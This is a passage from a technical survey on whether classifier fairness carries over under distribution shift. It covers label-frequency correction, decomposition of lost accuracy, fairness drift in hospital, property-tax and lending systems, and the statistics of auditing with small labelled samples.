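$$(\pi_0'-\pi_0)(\text{TPR}_0-\text{FPR}_0)=(\pi_1'-\pi_1)(\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1),$$

where the primes mark the target. If the rule separates repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, their repayment rates must move by the same number of percentage points. Asiaee and Aryan also remark that parity is safe when both rates change by the same factor, which contradicts this condition. Suppose that each group's true positive rate is 0.6 above its false positive rate, and that repayment halves from 40% to 20% in one group and from 60% to 30% in the other. The acceptance rates then fall by 12 and 18 points, so a gap of 6 points appears.

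A developer who expects label frequency to change therefore has a reason to prefer equalised odds, while one who expects only the relation between features and labels to change has a reason to prefer demographic parity. Neither reason is evidence that the chosen measure is ethically right.

### Correcting for a change in label frequency

Unlabelled data say more under this assumption than one might expect. A lender that trusts its source error rates can turn the acceptance formula around:

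$$\pi_a=\frac{\text{acceptance}_a-\text{FPR}_a}{\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a}.$$

If the rule accepts 38% of a group in the target, then $\pi_a=(0.38-0.2)/0.6=0.3$, which the lender has estimated correctly without seeing any repayments. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies sampling error, so an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate becomes 1.7 points in $\pi_a$. With a denominator of 0.1, the same error becomes 10 points.

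Asiaee and Aryan build their correction, TAP-GPPS, on this idea:

1. Train a model on the source that outputs accurate probabilities, and record each group's share of good outcomes.
2. Estimate each group's share in the target, either with the formula above or with an iterative method. The iterative method guesses the share, corrects every target probability for the guess, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats.
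3. Multiply each person's odds of the good outcome by $\dfrac{\pi_{\text{target},a}\,(1-\pi_{\text{source},a})}{\pi_{\text{source},a}\,(1-\pi_{\text{target},a})}$.
4. Choose a common acceptance rate, and set each group's threshold so that the rule accepts that share of the group in the target.

When the repayment rate falls from 50% to 30%, the factor in step 3 is 0.43. A high saver's odds of repaying fall from 4 to 1.7, which lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.63. A low saver's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

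In a simulation, the groups' shares of good outcomes changed from 30% and 50% in the source to 50% and 30% in the target. The table gives averages over ten runs. The equalised odds gap is the sum of the differences between the groups in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| New thresholds, probabilities not corrected | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
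| Full correction, iterative estimate | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Thresholds tuned on target labels | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 |

The thresholds accounted for nearly all of the change in parity, as one would expect, because measuring parity needs no labels. The corrected probabilities matter more for estimating how accurate the result is. The table also shows that adjusting for parity broke equalised odds, which would otherwise have held after the shift.

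On the Adult income data, the method cut the parity gap between men and women from 0.189 to 0.013 when the shares of high earners were 15% and 40%, while accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.821. When the shares were 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004 and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. In the simulation, about 500 unlabelled cases per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05. In both experiments, though, Asiaee and Aryan produced the shift by changing only the label frequencies, so the assumption was true by construction.

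A developer can use unlabelled data to catch some violations of the assumption that only label frequency changes. Under that assumption, a group's mix of features in the target must be a blend of the mixes among its repayers and its defaulters in the source. In the loan example, the share of high savers must be between 20% and 80%, so a region where it is 10% would disprove the assumption. The condition is much stricter with many features. Unlabelled data can never disprove covariate shift, because covariate shift is compatible with any mix of features.

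### How often the label relation changes

The earlier examples from census data, skin photographs and chest X-rays showed that fairness can fail to carry over to real populations, but they did not show how often the cause is a change in the relation between features and labels.

Liu and colleagues measured the causes for tabular data by testing 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on census, taxi and traffic-accident records from different places and years. To separate the accuracy lost to changes in the features from the accuracy lost to changes in the relation between features and labels, they used a technique from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It constructs a shared population from the kinds of people common in both source and target, then evaluates the model on it twice, once with source outcomes and once with target outcomes. Since the people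 are the same, the difference between the two results comes from the change in the relation between features and labels. The rest of the loss comes from differences in features between the shared population and the source and target populations. The technique needs labels from the target, so it explains a loss after the fact.

For example, suppose that high savers fall from half of a population to a fifth, and that low savers' chance of repaying rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The accuracy of the original loan rule falls from 80% to 64%. In the shared population, 32% are high savers, and the rule's accuracy is 80% with source outcomes and 66% with target outcomes. The technique therefore attributes about 14 of the 16 points lost to the change in the relation between savings and repayment.

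The table shows the six natural shifts that Liu and colleagues selected for close study, with results for a standard tree-based model, XGBoost.

| Task | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to label relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above \$50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
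| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

In 87% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in the relation between features and labels accounted for over half of the loss. (The introduction says 80%, for pairs where these changes were the primary cause.) Only the shift over time came mostly from changes in the features. This may partly explain why Ding and colleagues found fairness steadier across years than across states.

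The result weakens the case for assuming covariate shift by default, but it concerns only accuracy. Covariate shift can make a classifier much less fair without reducing its accuracy, as in the loan example, where accuracy stays at 80%. A study that selects pairs by lost accuracy will miss such cases, so we can't tell from these data how often covariate shift is the main reason that a classifier becomes unfair.

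The same caution applies to their finding that methods with fairness constraints performed about as well as plain XGBoost. They compared accuracy and related scores, not fairness gaps. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 8 data sets and 45 methods, and again found that changes in the relation between features and labels were the most common. Methods that train against a worst case did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

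A more recent test did include fairness methods for their own sake. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on data from 20,000 Californians to predict who has public health insurance, then tested them on eight states, including California, over 100 runs. Three existing fairness methods gave results very close to those of an ordinary classifier in every state. Coverage rates in these data are similar across racial groups, which may have left the methods little to correct.

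### Fairness drift in hospitals, housing and credit

In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), the largest medical study to follow fairness over time, Davis, Dorn and colleagues used data on 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on the 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested the unchanged models every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

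The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three models, as did the gap in specificity (one minus the false positive rate). Accuracy was initially 9 to 12.5 points higher for women. Both gaps also grew between Black and White patients in the pneumonia model, where performance fell faster for Black patients. The readmission model lost the most accuracy overall, yet its racial gaps stayed stable, so overall performance was a poor guide to fairness.

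Davis and colleagues didn't separate the kinds of shift, but a change in label frequency within each sex can't alone explain their results. It would have left a fixed model's specificity constant for both sexes, and specificity drifted for both. The models' probabilities also became less accurate over the decade. This suggests that the relation between features and labels changed, because a model that had learned the true probabilities would have stayed calibrated under covariate shift. However, an imperfect model can lose calibration under covariate shift too.

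They also tried updating the models whenever the probabilities drifted for patients as a whole. Six updates brought the readmission model's gaps between the sexes back to about where they began. Two updates to the mortality model only slowed the widening. Four updates to the pneumonia model didn't affect the gap between the sexes or close the one between Black and White patients. This makes sense because each update recalibrated everyone's predictions by the same formula, without taking the groups into account. With a fixed cutoff, that is much like moving the cutoff for everyone.

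Property tax provides a clear example of labels changing while a system's outputs stay the same. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied Cook County, Illinois, which revalues each home every three years. The system outputs home values rather than classes, and it is unfair if it overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio of assessment to sale price was about 27% lower for a home that sold for twice as much as another. By 2022, prices had nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and risen by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. While the 2017 assessments were still in force, this gap shrank to about 23%, so the assessments became fairer without being changed.

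That drift also distorted the later evaluation of a new algorithm. The county's machine-learning system removed about half of the disparity in Chicago in 2021 but had no detectable effect on it in the southern suburbs in 2023, partly because market changes had already reduced the disparity there.

Evidence from consumer lending is weaker. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, the parity gap by race stayed between about 0.01 and 0.03 across test years, while the true positive rate gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.08. The largest changes came in 2020 and 2021, but they are only partly natural because the study simulated recession conditions for those years. Lenders also have trouble measuring true positive rates. If a lender has outcomes only for people its rule accepted, every repayer in its records is someone it accepted, so the measured rate is 100% in both groups. It can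 still check predictive parity, which concerns only accepted applicants, but it needs some information about the people it rejected to check equal opportunity.

Employers often buy screening software from a vendor who updates it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that they then can't tell whether a change in fairness came from the applicants or from the update. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency, found that disparities varied over time and that overall parity could hide large differences between stages of the process.

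### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method for a new population has settings to choose, such as the weight on a fairness penalty. Without labels from that population, a developer can measure the demographic parity gap for each setting but needs an assumption to estimate accuracy or gaps in error rates.

Under covariate shift, the developer can estimate each candidate's target error by importance weighting on labelled source data set aside for the purpose. If label frequency changes instead, Asiaee and Aryan show that the target error is

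$$\sum_a P_{\text{target}}(a)\bigl[\pi_{\text{target},a}(1-\text{TPR}_a)+(1-\pi_{\text{target},a})\,\text{FPR}_a\bigr],$$

where the error rates come from the source and the remaining terms from unlabelled target data.

These two estimates can lead to opposite choices from the same data. In the loan example's target population, 20% of group 1 are high savers. Suppose the lender is choosing between accepting only these high savers and accepting nobody from the group. As calculated earlier, 32% of the group would repay under covariate shift, and nobody would if only the label frequency changed. Accepting the high savers has an error rate of 20% in both cases, while accepting nobody has an error rate of 32% in the first case and 0% in the second. Tuning without labels therefore can't correct a wrong assumption about the shift. A cautious lender could calculate both estimates and choose the option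 with the lower worst-case error rate, which here is accepting the high savers (20% against 32%).

Tuning on source data alone is simpler but seems to give much worse results. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues chose settings on source data by average accuracy, by the accuracy of the worst-off subgroup, and by the smallest difference between subgroups, and found no significant difference among the three. Choosing by accuracy on labelled target data worked substantially better, both for tree-based models and for methods that train against a worst case. A lender with several existing regions can get part of this improvement by leaving out one region at a time and choosing the settings that work best on the regions left out.

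### What a few labelled cases add

Even a small labelled sample reveals changes that unlabelled applications cannot, however many there are, but its usefulness depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Suppose the lender in the loan example learns the outcomes of 250 randomly chosen applicants from the target population, including people its rule would reject. It can then estimate overall accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. But only about 40 of the 250 are repayers in group 1 and about 63 are repayers in group 0, so the margin of error on the gap in true positive rates is about 18 points. The sample is large enough to show that a 30-point gap exists, but too small to show that a repair has brought it below 10 points.

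If the lender trusts everything except the repayment rate of group 1's low savers, it can estimate that rate more precisely by sampling only them. In a random sample of 100 applicants, about 40 are low savers from group 1. If 20% of them repay, the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from 8% to 32%, which puts the true positive rate gap between 0.08 and 0.42. If all 100 are low savers from group 1, the interval runs from 12% to 28% and the gap from 0.18 to 0.38. Either sample costs money, because the lender has to make loans, expects most of the loans to fail, and then has to wait to see which are repaid. A hospital that predicts complications within 30 days gets its labels much sooner and without changing anyone's treatment.

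Liu and colleagues propose a way to find the people to concentrate on when there are many features. They weight the source and target data to resemble each other, train one outcome model on each, and fit a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. When they compared California with Puerto Rico using XGBoost, the predictions differed most for college-educated women over 30 who worked full time in fields such as management, finance and education. Adding 250 labelled cases from such a group to the training data raised target accuracy more than adding 250 random ones. However, the search uses labelled target data, so it suits a developer who already has some labels and is deciding where to get more.

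The largest differences were among women, which also matters for fairness. If the relation between features and labels changes for one sex in particular, error rates that were equal in the source population are likely to differ in the target, and a small random sample may contain few of the people affected.

Small labelled samples can also mislead. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits that test whether updating a model has changed its fairness gap by more than half a percentage point. Each audit had 1,250 labelled cases in each of ten periods. In one setting, with a standard method for calculating confidence intervals, 1,919 of 2,000 audits were inconclusive, 78 reached the right conclusion and 3 the wrong one. A different calculation on the same data gave 376 right conclusions and 43 wrong ones, 13 of which were that unfairness had fallen when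 it hadn't.

Ignoring the sign of differences between groups can cause errors in an audit, because chance differences then always count as unfairness. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, a model with no true gap shows an average gap of 2 percentage points when the auditor has 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other. A comparison between two models can therefore go wrong in either direction, depending on which has the smaller true gap.

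The sample also has to represent the target population. Ceross and Zhu compared regularly updated models for predicting employment with unchanged ones, using census data from 29 states over ten years. When every survey record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 percentage points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represented, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points, even though the predictions were the same. Under both weightings, updating raised the false positive rate for Black people.
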